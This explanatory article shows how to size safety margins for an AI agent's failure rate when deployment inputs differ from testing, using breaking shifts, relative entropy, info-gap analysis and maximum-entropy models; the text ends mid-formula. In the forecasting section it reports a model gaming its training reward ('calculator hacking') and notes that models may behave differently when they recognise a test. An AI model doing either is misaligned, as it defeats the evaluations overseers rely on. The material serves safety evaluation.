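# Setting safety margins for AI behaviour when deployment conditions are unknown

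## Training conditions, deployment conditions and the margin between them

Developers train and test an AI system under one set of conditions, and people then use it under another. The *reference distribution* is the mix of inputs and conditions in training and testing. The *deployment distribution* is the mix in actual use. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. Nobody can measure the shift before it happens, so a cautious developer leaves a *safety margin* between the failure rate found in testing and the highest failure rate acceptable in use. The problem is deciding how large to make this margin.

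A distribution here is a list of what can happen and how often. (Many machine-learning papers call the deployment distribution the "test distribution", which is confusing when the tests come before release.) Much of machine learning assumes that the training and deployment distributions are the same. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Shifts* that this seldom holds in real applications. They trained models to predict the type of precipitation from data on tropical, dry and mild climates. A single model was right 66.7% of the time on held-out data from those climates, but 44.5% of the time on data from snowy and polar climates gathered later in the year. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, cites neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

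### Mix shift and conditional shift

A system's failure rate can be calculated by multiplying each kind of input's share of the total by how often the system fails on that kind, then adding the results. The rate can therefore change when the mix of inputs shifts, even if the system stays the same. Software engineers have long computed reliability this way, and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that the reliability of language models should be computed the same way. Two people can run the same program and see different failure rates because one keeps entering inputs that trigger a fault and the other almost never does. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who draws nine questions in ten from the easier set would see about 87% right answers, while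 someone who draws nine in ten from the harder set would see about 59%.

That is a *mix shift* (covariate shift in the technical literature), a change in how often each kind of input occurs while behaviour on each kind stays the same. For example, a driver who copes well on dry roads but occasionally skids on ice will have more accidents after moving from Lisbon to Tromsø, even though she drives no worse on ice than before.

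A *conditional shift* is a change in how often the system fails on the same kind of input. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of house prices. A city-centre flat could lose much of its value during COVID-19 even though its rooms and address stayed the same, so a program that had priced it well in 2019 would now get it wrong.

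Both can happen at once, and simple algebra separates their effects. Let kind k have share p_k in testing and q_k in deployment, and let the system fail on it at rate r_k in testing and r′_k in deployment. The overall failure rate then changes by exactly

Σ (q_k − p_k) r_k + Σ q_k (r′_k − r_k)

where the left-hand sum is the effect of the new mix at the old rates, and the right-hand sum is the effect of the new rates, weighted by the new mix. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses this split to diagnose why a model's performance has dropped.

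The distinction between conditional shift and mix shift depends on how finely the assessor sorts the inputs. Zhao cites tests in which one language model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points when the formatting of the prompt changed but its meaning did not. New users with different formatting habits produce a conditional shift if the assessor treats all formats of a question as one kind of input, but a mix shift if the assessor lists each format separately. A margin calculated for mix shift therefore protects only against changes in how often the listed kinds of input occur.

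Some inputs fit neither description. Measuring a conditional shift means comparing failure on one kind of input before and after release, which is impossible for a kind that never came up before release. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of conditional shift can then take any value. They instead compare each new input with nearby old ones, but their error bound requires the model's output to change gradually as the input changes. Plaut gives an example where nearness is little help. A robot learns to make coffee on a worktop that is always clear, but in deployment there is a vase on it. Everything in the robot's training is compatible with breaking the vase being bad, good or neutral.

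### An agent with a limit of 1%

A small example makes it possible to compare different ways of setting a margin. An AI agent carries out tasks, and in testing 2% of them are unusual. The agent fails on 5% of the unusual tasks and on 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is

0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00198, or 0.198%.

Slightly more than half of all its failures come from the 2% of tasks that are unusual. Now let s stand for the share of unusual tasks in deployment, whatever that turns out to be. If the agent's behaviour on each kind of task stays the same, its failure rate is

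0.05s + 0.001(1 − s) = 0.001 + 0.049s.

At s = 2% this gives the earlier failure rate of 0.198%, and at s = 10% it gives 0.59%. Each extra percentage point of unusual tasks adds about 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate.

The *limit* is the highest acceptable failure rate in deployment, which is 1% for this agent. The safety margin is the gap between the measured rate and the limit. It can be stated as a difference, 1% − 0.198% = 0.802 percentage points, or as a factor, 1 / 0.198, which is about 5. Engineers have long used both forms. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003) defines the margin as the "difference or ratio" between the value at which a component fails and the actual value in the plant.

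A margin can look very different in the two forms. A second agent, for example, fails on 4.2% of tasks and has a limit of 5%. Its margin is 0.8 percentage points as a difference, practically the same as the first agent's, but only 1.2 as a factor. If deployment conditions double every failure rate, the first agent's rate rises to about 0.4%, well inside its limit, while the second's rises to 8.4%. A factor is the better guide when failure rates multiply like this, but a difference is easier to use with a formula such as 0.001 + 0.049s, in which each extra unusual task adds a fixed amount.

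Even in nuclear engineering, safety margin is "a fuzzy term", according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005). Some engineers use it to mean the distance from a plant's predicted performance to the regulator's limit, and others use it to mean the distance from that limit to actual loss of function. For the agent, only the first distance counts as margin. Whoever set the limit at 1% may have chosen a figure well below the rate at which serious harm begins, but the agent can't use that extra room while it is working. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also asks developers of the most advanced models to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable.

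### What more tests can reduce

A developer estimates a failure rate by counting failures in tests, and the estimate can be unreliable when there are few tests. Part of any margin therefore has to allow for *sampling error*, the chance difference between the failure rate in the tests and the true rate under the same conditions.

In the simplest case, the agent passes all of n independent tests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note addressed particularly to surgeons, takes the rule from the statistician Hanley's 1983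 paper *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

By this rule the agent needs 300 tests without a failure to bring the upper bound on its failure rate down to the 1% limit. With 3,000, the bound falls to 0.1%. But the bound depends heavily on whether the tests are independent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had language models read chemical hazard statements for nine substances, submitting each substance ten times. On the seven substances with several hazard statements, the best model made no errors in 70 runs. If those are 70 independent tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 4%. If repeating a substance adds no information, there are only seven tests, and the bound is about 35%.

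More tests and more varied tests will shrink this part of the margin. If the developer draws them from the same reference distribution, they won't reduce the part that allows for shift. After a million such tests of the agent, the measured failure rate would be very close to 0.198%, but if 10% of tasks in deployment are unusual, the agent will fail on 0.59% of all deployment tasks. Zhao points out that, in general, more observations reduce sampling uncertainty but do not by themselves correct an unrepresentative mix.

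A system can pass every test and still fail often on unusual tasks. Of 300 tests drawn from the reference distribution, only about six will be unusual tasks. Passing all six is compatible, at the same 95% level, with a failure rate of 39% on such tasks. The developer can truthfully report an upper bound of 1% on the overall failure rate while knowing very little about the tasks that would matter most if the mix changed.

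Testing unusual tasks far more often than they occur, then weighting the results back to the expected mix, partly solves this problem. Zhao describes this method, which is called importance sampling. It gives good estimates of the 5% and the 0.1% separately, and anyone can use them to calculate the failure rate for any s, but it cannot determine s. To separate the problem of estimating the two percentages from the problem of not knowing s, the example treats the 5% and the 0.1% as known exactly, so the agent's whole margin is available to absorb shift.

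### Entropy, relative entropy and a prior over shifts

Reasoning about an unknown mix takes some vocabulary from probability theory. *Entropy* is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. To compute it, multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add up the products and change the sign; the unit is the nat. For the agent's test mix of 2% and 98% the entropy is

−(0.02 ln 0.02 + 0.98 ln 0.98) = 0.098 nats.

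Entropy is 0.693 nats for an even split between unusual and ordinary tasks, the maximum for two kinds, and zero for a mix with only one kind. The test mix is therefore near the low end of this range. A maximum-entropy model is the most spread-out distribution, as measured by entropy, that agrees with a few stated facts.

*Relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. For each kind of task, take the logarithm of its deployment share divided by its reference share, multiply by the deployment share, and add up. If unusual tasks rise from 2% to 10%, the relative entropy is

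0.10 ln(0.10/0.02) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.98) = 0.084 nats.

This number measures how quickly someone reading the deployment log could tell a 10% mix from a 2% mix. If the true share is 10%, each task in the log adds 0.084 nats of evidence on average, so it takes about 36 tasks to reach odds of 20 to 1. The order of the two distributions matters, because if the true share is 2%, each task adds only 0.051 nats on average. If deployment includes a kind of task that never appeared in testing, the relative entropy is infinite, which is the same problem as the vase on the worktop. Relative entropy is one way to set the boundary of an ambiguity set, a set of deployment distributions that an assessor treats as possible without assigning probabilities among them.

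A *prior over shifts* assigns probabilities to the possible deployment distributions, which for the agent means to the possible values of s. Suppose a developer gives a 70% chance to s staying at 2%, a 20% chance to s = 10% and a 10% chance to s = 30%. The corresponding failure rates are 0.198%, 0.59% and 1.57%. Their weighted average is 0.41%, less than half the limit, but there is a 10% chance that the agent's failure rate will exceed the limit by more than half.

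Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. If failures add up across many independent deployments, the average may be the right measure, but a developer with a single deployment and a firm limit would care more about the one chance in ten. Either way, the answer depends heavily on the 10% probability that the developer assigned to s = 30%, so it is fair to ask where that figure came from. Tunctürk and colleagues consider it rarely defensible to commit to a single prior over the mix of tasks when the log of actual use is short, and a new product has no log before release.

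### Changes other than s

The formula 0.001 + 0.049s also assumes that the 5% and the 0.1% hold in deployment, which is not guaranteed even if testing measured them exactly. If s rises to 10% and the agent fails on 8% of unusual tasks instead of 5%, its overall failure rate is 0.89%. The change in mix accounts for 0.39 percentage points of the increase. The agent's worse performance on unusual tasks accounts for the other 0.30, which a margin sized for the mix alone would not cover.

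*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how large such changes can be. The researchers tried to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. The forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate after release, with errors in both directions. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the model's training reward. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

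Williams and colleagues then separated the error due to changed conversations from the error due to a changed environment, such as tools that behaved differently in the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The mix of inputs therefore mattered less than how the model behaved on the same inputs in different surroundings. They also point out that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, a source of conditional shift that has no counterpart in house prices.

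One should not apply these factors directly to the agent, because OpenAI had a large, recent sample of real use, and a developer who has only hand-written tests probably starts with a less accurate estimate. Still, a factor of 5 would have been enough for an error of 2.5 but far too small for an error of 21. What must the developer know or assume about s, and about changes other than s, before calling the agent's factor of 5 enough?

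## Finding how large a shift the limit can bear

Part of the answer needs no probabilities. Set the agent's failure rate equal to its limit and solve for s:

0.001 + 0.049s = 0.01, so s = 0.009 / 0.049 = 18.4%.

The agent's failure rate stays within the limit as long as unusual tasks make up no more than 18.4% of all tasks, about nine times their share in testing. An increase to that share is the *breaking shift*, the smallest shift that pushes the failure rate to the limit. A developer can calculate it from test results before release, without predicting how people will use the agent.

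The calculation covers only what the developer allows to vary, which here was just s. So the developer has to list what may change before doing the calculation.

### What may change

The most obvious thing that can shift is the mix of inputs. *CLINC* is a benchmark of requests to a virtual assistant, some of them outside the assistant's scope. According to *Available Guardrails* (2026), out-of-scope requests make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test mixture, so the share nearly triples within one benchmark. If the agent's share of unusual tasks tripled to 6%, it would fail on 0.39% of all tasks, which is well within the limit.

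Behaviour on the same inputs can also change, and the inputs may not show it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares a model's data. For example, a model that predicts which customers will leave might suddenly receive many zeros in the column for phone calls, either because customers have stopped calling or because the call log is broken. The column looks the same in both cases, but the effect on the model's accuracy may be very different.

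The tools and settings around the system can shift too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists tool interfaces that change over time, out-of-date information in an agent's memory and inputs longer than any in training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds permissions, feedback and the behaviour of other actors. An agent can also change its own inputs. If it gets a booking wrong, its next task may be to handle the customer's complaint, which is an unusual task.

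Wholly new kinds of input also belong on the list, but the breaking shift can't account for them because they have no measured failure rate to put into the formula.

Several entries can change together. Suppose every failure rate is m times as high in deployment as in testing. The agent then reaches its limit when m(0.001 + 0.049s) = 0.01, which gives a different breaking share for each m:

| Failure rates multiplied by | Share of unusual tasks at which the agent reaches 1% |
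|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4% |
| 1.5 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 2.0% |

OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the true rates. If the agent's failure rates were wrong by a factor of 2, it could still stay within the limit after a fourfold rise in unusual tasks, but an error of a factor of 5 would leave almost no room for any change in the mix of tasks.

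### Settings that the deployer chooses

Deployers cause some of these changes themselves. A company may test a model at full numerical precision and then run a compressed version to save memory. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how this switch can affect a safeguard.

The safeguard was conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a multiple-choice question, the model gives each option a probability, and the method returns every option above a cut-off. The developer chooses the cut-off by calibration, which means running the model on questions with known answers and finding the level at which the returned sets contain the right answer at the chosen rate. The proportion of sets that contain the right answer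 is the *coverage*.

Doula and Mühlhäuser varied two settings. One was numerical precision. The other was temperature, a number that controls how strongly the model concentrates probability on its favourite answer. Three levels of precision and four temperatures made twelve combinations. The researchers fixed deployment at the lowest precision and the lowest temperature, calibrated under each of the twelve combinations, and averaged the results over eight small language models:

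| Dataset | Coverage with matching settings | Average with mismatched settings | Worst mismatched setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On a fourth dataset, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The large drop in coverage was on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam-style questions, where the safeguard missed the right answer about 10% of the time when the settings matched and 36% of the time, on average, when they didn't. The questions and the trained models were the same throughout.

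Temperature probably caused most of the drop in coverage. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, a low temperature gives the right answer very little probability, so it falls below a cut-off chosen at a higher temperature. When the researchers averaged over all four deployment temperatures, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.842 instead of 0.639.

The wording of a developer's instructions is a setting too. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), rewording the prompt substantially changed how a language model sorted borrowers by risk, even though the facts and classification rules stayed the same.

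The deployer controls the settings, unlike the behaviour of users. The easiest remedy is to deploy with the settings used in testing, which removes them as a source of shift. If that's impossible, the deployer can calibrate under every setting that might occur and keep the most cautious cut-off. This restored coverage in nearly all of Doula and Mühlhäuser's cases, but it made the lists of possible answers longer.

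### Searching test data for the worst mix

With only two kinds of task, it is easy to see which mix would hurt the agent's performance. Real inputs differ in hundreds of ways, so the developer has to search for the harmful mix. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) do this with existing test data in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*.

The user of their method chooses some variables, Z, whose distribution must stay fixed, and others, W, whose distribution given Z may shift. Call the remaining variables V. The distribution of the data is then a product of three parts,

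P(V | W, Z) × P(W | Z) × P(Z),

and only the middle part changes. The user also chooses a proportion, such as 40%. The method looks for the 40% of test cases with the highest expected loss, on condition that Z has the same distribution among them as in the full data. To find these cases, it estimates the expected loss for each combination of W and Z, and then, for each value of Z, the level that separates the worst 40% from the rest. A correction keeps errors in these two estimates from biasing the result.

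The condition on Z keeps the search realistic. When the researchers let all of a diagnostic model's inputs shift, the worst subsample had a very different age distribution from the real patients. The age distribution did not change when they let only doctors' decisions to order a test shift.

Of the agent's 10,000 tests, 200 are unusual. The method would keep those 200 and discard ordinary tests. The worst 1,089 tests are the 200 unusual ones plus 889 ordinary ones, so 18.4% of them are unusual. The agent therefore reaches its limit on the worst 11% of its test data.

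Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model was trained on emergency records from a hospital where doctors ordered a particular lab test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, doctors ordered it for 23%. In the first hospital's data, the worst subsample had the same 23% ordering rate when it contained 39% of the cases. The model's estimated accuracy on that subsample roughly equalled its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

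This is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of hospitals in the same health network. The agreement was also closer than the method requires, because actual accuracy only has to be no lower than the worst case. The more practical result may be the warning that the model does worse in hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively, although doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

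The method can't assess situations missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department. Their estimates also become noisier as the subsample shrinks, so a developer looking for a rare but terrible mix of situations needs a lot of data.

### Measuring the smallest harmful shift

Choosing a proportion amounts to choosing the size of the shift in advance. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, start from the acceptable level of performance instead. They define a system's *stability* as the smallest relative entropy, measured from the reference distribution, at which the average cost reaches a chosen threshold:

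minimise D(Q‖P) over all Q for which the average cost under Q is at least y.

Here P is the reference distribution, Q is a shifted one, D is their relative entropy and y is the threshold. To find the solution, we multiply the probability of each case under P by e^(λ × cost), rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, and raise λ until the average cost reaches y. This moves probability from low-cost cases to high-cost ones.

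For the agent, the cost of a task is the failure rate for its kind, and y is 1%. The solution is the mix with 18.4% unusual tasks, which has a relative entropy of about 0.26 nats.

The smallest harmful shift falls from 0.26 nats to only 0.008 if the outcomes of individual tasks may shift as well as the mix. The share of unusual tasks then rises only from 2% to 2.4%, but the failure rate rises from 5% to 21% on unusual tasks and from 0.1% to 0.5% on ordinary ones. This shift is also much harder to detect. Someone checking a deployment log would need about 365 tasks to reach odds of 20 to 1, compared with about 12 for the shift in mix alone. A developer who reports only the 0.26 figure is assuming that behaviour on each kind of task will stay the same.

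Namkoong and colleagues tested whether a model's stability under shifts predicts how well it performs on later data. Using a 2015 US health survey, they trained three models to predict whether a low-income person had recently visited a doctor. The models had almost the same error rates, between 14.9% and 15.3%. The researchers then let ten variables shift and computed how large a shift, measured by relative entropy, would raise each model's error rate to 44%. The result was 0.64 for boosted decision trees, 0.71 for a random forest and 0.97 for logistic regression. On data from later years, the boosted trees did much worse while the other two held up. The boosted trees had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed a lot over time.

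So the measure identified the fragile model, which ordinary test accuracy had not. It was less useful for judging how much the differences between scores mattered. The small gap between 0.64 and 0.71 separated a model that deteriorated from one that didn't, while the larger gap between 0.71 and 0.97 made no visible difference. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

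For the agent, a threshold that depends on the expected shift seems better than a universal cut-off. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) turns relative entropy into a number between 0 and 1 by taking e^(−D), where D is the smallest relative entropy that would overturn a statistical finding. Values near 1 mean that a tiny shift is enough. From experience, Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating anything above 0.6 as a sign of instability, though they note that such thresholds should depend on the shift one expects. The same formula gives the agent 0.77, which counts as unstable even though the share of unusual tasks would have to rise ninefold.

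These measures only reweight cases that are already in the test data. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also allows the cases themselves to change, for instance through measurement errors. It assigns one penalty to altering a case and another to changing its weight, then finds the combination with the smallest total penalty that pushes the loss to the threshold. This covers more of the list, but the answer depends on the penalties the analyst chooses. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) also cautions that a worst case gives false confidence if the list of shifts leaves out important real-world changes.

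### Choosing the design that tolerates the most

The breaking shift can also help us choose between designs. This is the main idea of info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed from work on mechanical reliability. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* gives the central question as how wrong data and models can be before a design stops producing an adequate result.

An info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate and considers larger and larger sets of possibilities around it. The *robustness* of a design is the size of the largest set in which every possibility meets the requirement. If the estimate for the agent is s = 2% and the sets are ranges around it, the agent's robustness is 16.4 percentage points, the distance from 2% to 18.4%.

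Call this agent A, and compare it with an agent B that fails on 8% of unusual tasks but only 0.02% of ordinary ones. B fails less often in testing, on 0.18% of tasks against 0.198% for A. But B reaches the 1% limit when 12.3% of tasks are unusual, so A is more robust. With a stricter limit of 0.2%, B becomes more robust, because it can bear a 2.26% share of unusual tasks and A only 2.04%. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, considers such reversals a general feature of decisions under uncertainty, because the right choice depends on the outcome required. He uses Herbert Simon's word *satisficing* for meeting a requirement instead of seeking the best possible result.

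Info-gap analysis differs from choosing the design with the best worst case, which requires someone to say how large the shift could be. If a developer were sure that s would never exceed 2.5%, B would have the slightly better worst case, 0.219% against 0.223% for A, but an info-gap analysis with a 1% limit would still favour A. Ben-Haim (2010) argues that people facing severe uncertainty often can't state a maximum shift but can state the worst result they would accept.

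Researchers in operations research have a related method called robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced. As *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes it, the user supplies an acceptable cost target instead of a radius for the set of shifts. In its usual form, the method allows performance to miss the target, but only in proportion to the size of the shift. For the agents, it looks for the smallest number k such that

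failure rate at s − 1% ≤ k × |s − 2%| for every s from 0 to 100%.

A smaller k means a less fragile design. It is 0.041 for A and 0.071 for B, so A is again the better design. Unlike info-gap robustness, k also reflects how bad outcomes get beyond the shift that breaks the limit. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) presents a newer version that limits how far actual outcomes miss the target, whereas earlier versions limit the expected value.

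### Sniedovich's objection

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), he argues that the theory measures only local robustness and is therefore "utterly unsuitable" when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast. The analysis moves outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the result. Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* calls this area a "No Man's Land" and points out that expanding the range of possibilities would not change a design's robustness. He compares the theory to a treasure hunt that searches around Melbourne because of a rumour, when the treasure could be anywhere in Australia.

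Ben-Haim had replied in 2010 to the criticism that his analysis is only local. His sets usually grow without bound, so the analysis is not limited to a neighbourhood chosen in advance. It also does not assume that the estimate is right, since its purpose is to find how wrong the estimate can be. He also cites theorems showing that, under particular conditions, any change to a design that increases its robustness also increases its probability of success, even if nobody knows that probability.

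The first part of this reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the analysis ignores everything after the first failure even if the sets are unbounded. The theorems are more helpful, and agents A and B are an example of when they apply. A meets the 1% limit whenever s is at most 18.4%, and B whenever s is at most 12.3%. Every mix that is safe for B is therefore safe for A, so A is at least as likely to meet the limit whatever probabilities one assigns to s. The starting estimate of 2% doesn't matter, because A's breaking share is 18.4% from any starting point below it.

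This works because only one thing varies and more of it is always worse. Another agent, C, might fail on 40% of tasks involving one rare file format and on 0.1% of all others. It would reach the limit when that format made up 2.3% of tasks, so robust satisficing and an info-gap analysis that measures shifts by the change in shares would both rank it far below A. But no change in the mix of other tasks can push C over the limit, so C is much the safer choice if the deployer can block that format. Sniedovich is right here that the distance to the nearest failure is a poor guide to how much of the whole range is safe.

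The philosopher Jan Sprenger took a middle view in a 2011 passage that Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). Sprenger saw the approach's simplicity as a practical advantage, but thought that much depends on whether the best estimate is reasonable at all. The developer of an AI system can measure the reference distribution well, but can't be sure that deployment will be anywhere near it.

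### How likely is a shift of that size?

The breaking shift does not answer this question. It is 18.4% whether a company gives the agent to the same staff who supplied the test tasks or releases it to the public, although the public release is probably much riskier.

Relative entropy bounds the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample when the mix of tasks has not changed. In 100 tasks drawn at random from the test mix, the chance that at least 18.4% are unusual is below e^(−100 × 0.258), which is less than one in 100 billion. This bound does not give the probability that a new group of customers will bring more unusual tasks.

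Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the debate over smoking and lung cancer. Researchers calculated how strong a hidden factor, such as an unrecorded hormone, would have to be to explain away the link. The finding was credible because a factor that strong was unrealistic, which they could judge only from what they knew from outside the calculation.

The agent's developer needs the same kind of outside knowledge about unusual tasks. One developer might think s = 30% has a one in ten chance of occurring and another might think it has a one in a thousand chance, but both would calculate the same breaking shift.

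## Building a maximum-entropy model of the shift

A developer who can't say how likely a shift is may still know a few facts about deployment. A sales team might expect at least 10% of tasks to be unusual, or a hospital might know that its patients are younger on average than those in the training data. Many mixes of tasks or patients fit facts like these, so the developer needs a rule for choosing one.

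In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that fit the facts. He called this choice "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", because any distribution with less entropy is more concentrated than the facts require.

Suppose a six-sided die has averaged 4.5 over many rolls, when a fair die averages 3.5. A die that lands only on 4 and 5 could produce that average, and so could one that lands only on 3 and 6. The maximum-entropy distribution gives every face some probability. The probabilities rise by the same factor from each face to the next, from 5% for a one to 35% for a six.

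If the developer supplies no facts, the rule gives a strange answer for the agent. The mix with the greatest entropy is an even split between ordinary and unusual tasks, and under that mix the agent fails on 2.55% of tasks overall. The answer also depends on how the developer sorts the tasks. If she divides the ordinary ones into nine kinds, an even split over all ten kinds makes only 10% of tasks unusual, and the failure rate drops to 0.59%. Neither calculation uses the test mix, which is her best evidence.

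The statistician Solomon Kullback's principle of *minimum discriminating information* solves this problem. It says to choose, among the distributions that fit the facts, the one with the smallest relative entropy from a reference distribution. Jaynes's rule is the special case in which the reference distribution is even, because for m kinds of task

D(Q‖even split) = ln m − entropy of Q,

so minimising the left side maximises the entropy. For the agent, the natural reference is the test mix of 2% and 98%. Dividing the ordinary tasks more finely then makes no difference to the answer.

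A developer can apply these principles either to the deployment mix itself, which gives a single value of s and a single failure rate, or to the prior over shifts, which gives a probability for every range of values of s. The two are easy to confuse because people call both maximum-entropy models, but the same fact can lead to very different margins depending on which one the developer uses.

### From a few facts to one deployment mix

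Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, apply Kullback's principle to the deployment mix. They consider it hopeless to learn under an arbitrary, unknown shift, so they start from partial knowledge, which the user states as constraints on averages. In one example, a model for diagnosing heart disease is trained mostly on older men, but the user may know that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. In another, a manufacturer expects a recession to cut average demand by at least a certain percentage.

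Formally, the user picks a function ψ that measures something about each case, such as the patient's age, and a range E for its average. The possible deployment distributions are all those for which the average of ψ lies in E. The *information projection* is the one among them with the smallest relative entropy from the reference distribution P:

minimise D(Q‖P) over all Q for which the average of ψ under Q is in E.

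The solution reweights cases as in Namkoong and colleagues' smallest harmful shift, with ψ in place of cost. Each case gets the weight e^(t × ψ), and the user moves t away from zero only until the average of ψ reaches the range E. Statisticians call this *exponential tilting*.

For the agent, let ψ be 1 for an unusual task and 0 for an ordinary one, so that its average is s. If the developer knows that s is at least 10%, the tilt must raise the share of unusual tasks from 2% to 10%:

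0.02e^t / (0.02e^t + 0.98) = 0.10, so e^t = 5.44.

The projection puts s at exactly 10%, because relative entropy keeps growing as s moves further from 2%. Each unusual test result then counts 5.44 times as much as an ordinary one. The agent's predicted failure rate is 0.59%, which is 0.41 percentage points, or a factor of 1.7, below the limit.

Now suppose the developer knows only that s is between 1% and 30%. The test mix already satisfies this constraint, so the projection is the test mix. The predicted failure rate stays at 0.198% and the method adds no margin for shift, even though the agent would fail on 1.57% of tasks if s were 30%. Raising the upper limit, even to 100%, would not change the prediction.

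Facts about something other than s can also move the projection. Suppose 10% of the test tasks came from new customers, and that 11% of their tasks were unusual, compared with 1% for existing customers. (Together these give the 2% in the test mix.) If new customers will send at least 30% of tasks in deployment, the projection gives

s = 0.30 × 0.11 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 4%,

and a failure rate of about 0.30%, assuming that the agent copes equally well with both groups' unusual tasks. This is probably closer to how a real developer would use the method, since a company usually knows more about its customers than about the difficulty of their requests.

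The tilt depends only on ψ, so it doesn't change the relative probabilities of cases with the same value of ψ. In this example, new customers in deployment send the same proportion of unusual tasks as new customers in testing, and the agent still fails on 5% of them. Constraints on the inputs alone therefore produce a mix shift with no conditional shift. To model a conditional shift, the developer has to add a constraint on failures, such as a minimum failure rate on unusual tasks.

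Sutter and colleagues also prove that, for any deployment distribution containing only cases possible under the reference distribution, some constraint makes the projection equal to that distribution. This makes the method very flexible, but writing down the constraint requires knowing how the probability of each case will change. Tilting also cannot introduce a kind of task that has zero probability in the reference distribution.

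### Why choose the closest distribution?

The main mathematical justification is the *conditional limit theorem*. Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, proved a version of it to explain why maximum-entropy distributions appear in physics. If you roll a fair die in many long runs and keep only the runs that average 4.5, the probability that the first roll in a kept run is a six approaches 35% as the runs get longer. Jaynes's rule gives the same value.

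The same reasoning works for tasks. Suppose we repeatedly draw 1,000 tasks at random from the test mix and keep only the very rare samples in which at least 10% are unusual. Almost all of these samples contain 100 unusual tasks or barely more, because each additional one makes a sample about five times less likely. Their average share of unusual tasks is 10.02%. With larger samples, this average approaches the projection's 10%.

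Van Campenhout and Cover also discuss a theorem by Oscar Lanford for ranges. If the range contains the reference average, learning that a large sample's average fell inside it makes almost no difference, because a large sample's average would nearly always fall there. If the reference average lies outside the range, the limit is the tilted distribution whose average is at the nearest end of the range. The agent's range of 1% to 30% is an example of the first case, and its range of at least 10% is an example of the second.

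The theorem assumes that the cases come from the reference distribution and that an unusual average arises by chance. A deployment with 10% unusual tasks rarely arises that way. More likely, the company has sold the agent to different people, and nothing about new customers makes 10% more plausible than 15%. The theorem shows that the projection is right when the shift is due to chance, which is a weaker reason to use it when the customers have changed and no reason to think it cautious.

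### Allowing for a limited number of tests

The calculations so far treat the test results as exact. With few tests, the projection inherits their sampling error, so Sutter and colleagues add a *ball* around it. The ball contains every distribution Q that fits the facts and satisfies

D(projection‖Q) ≤ r,

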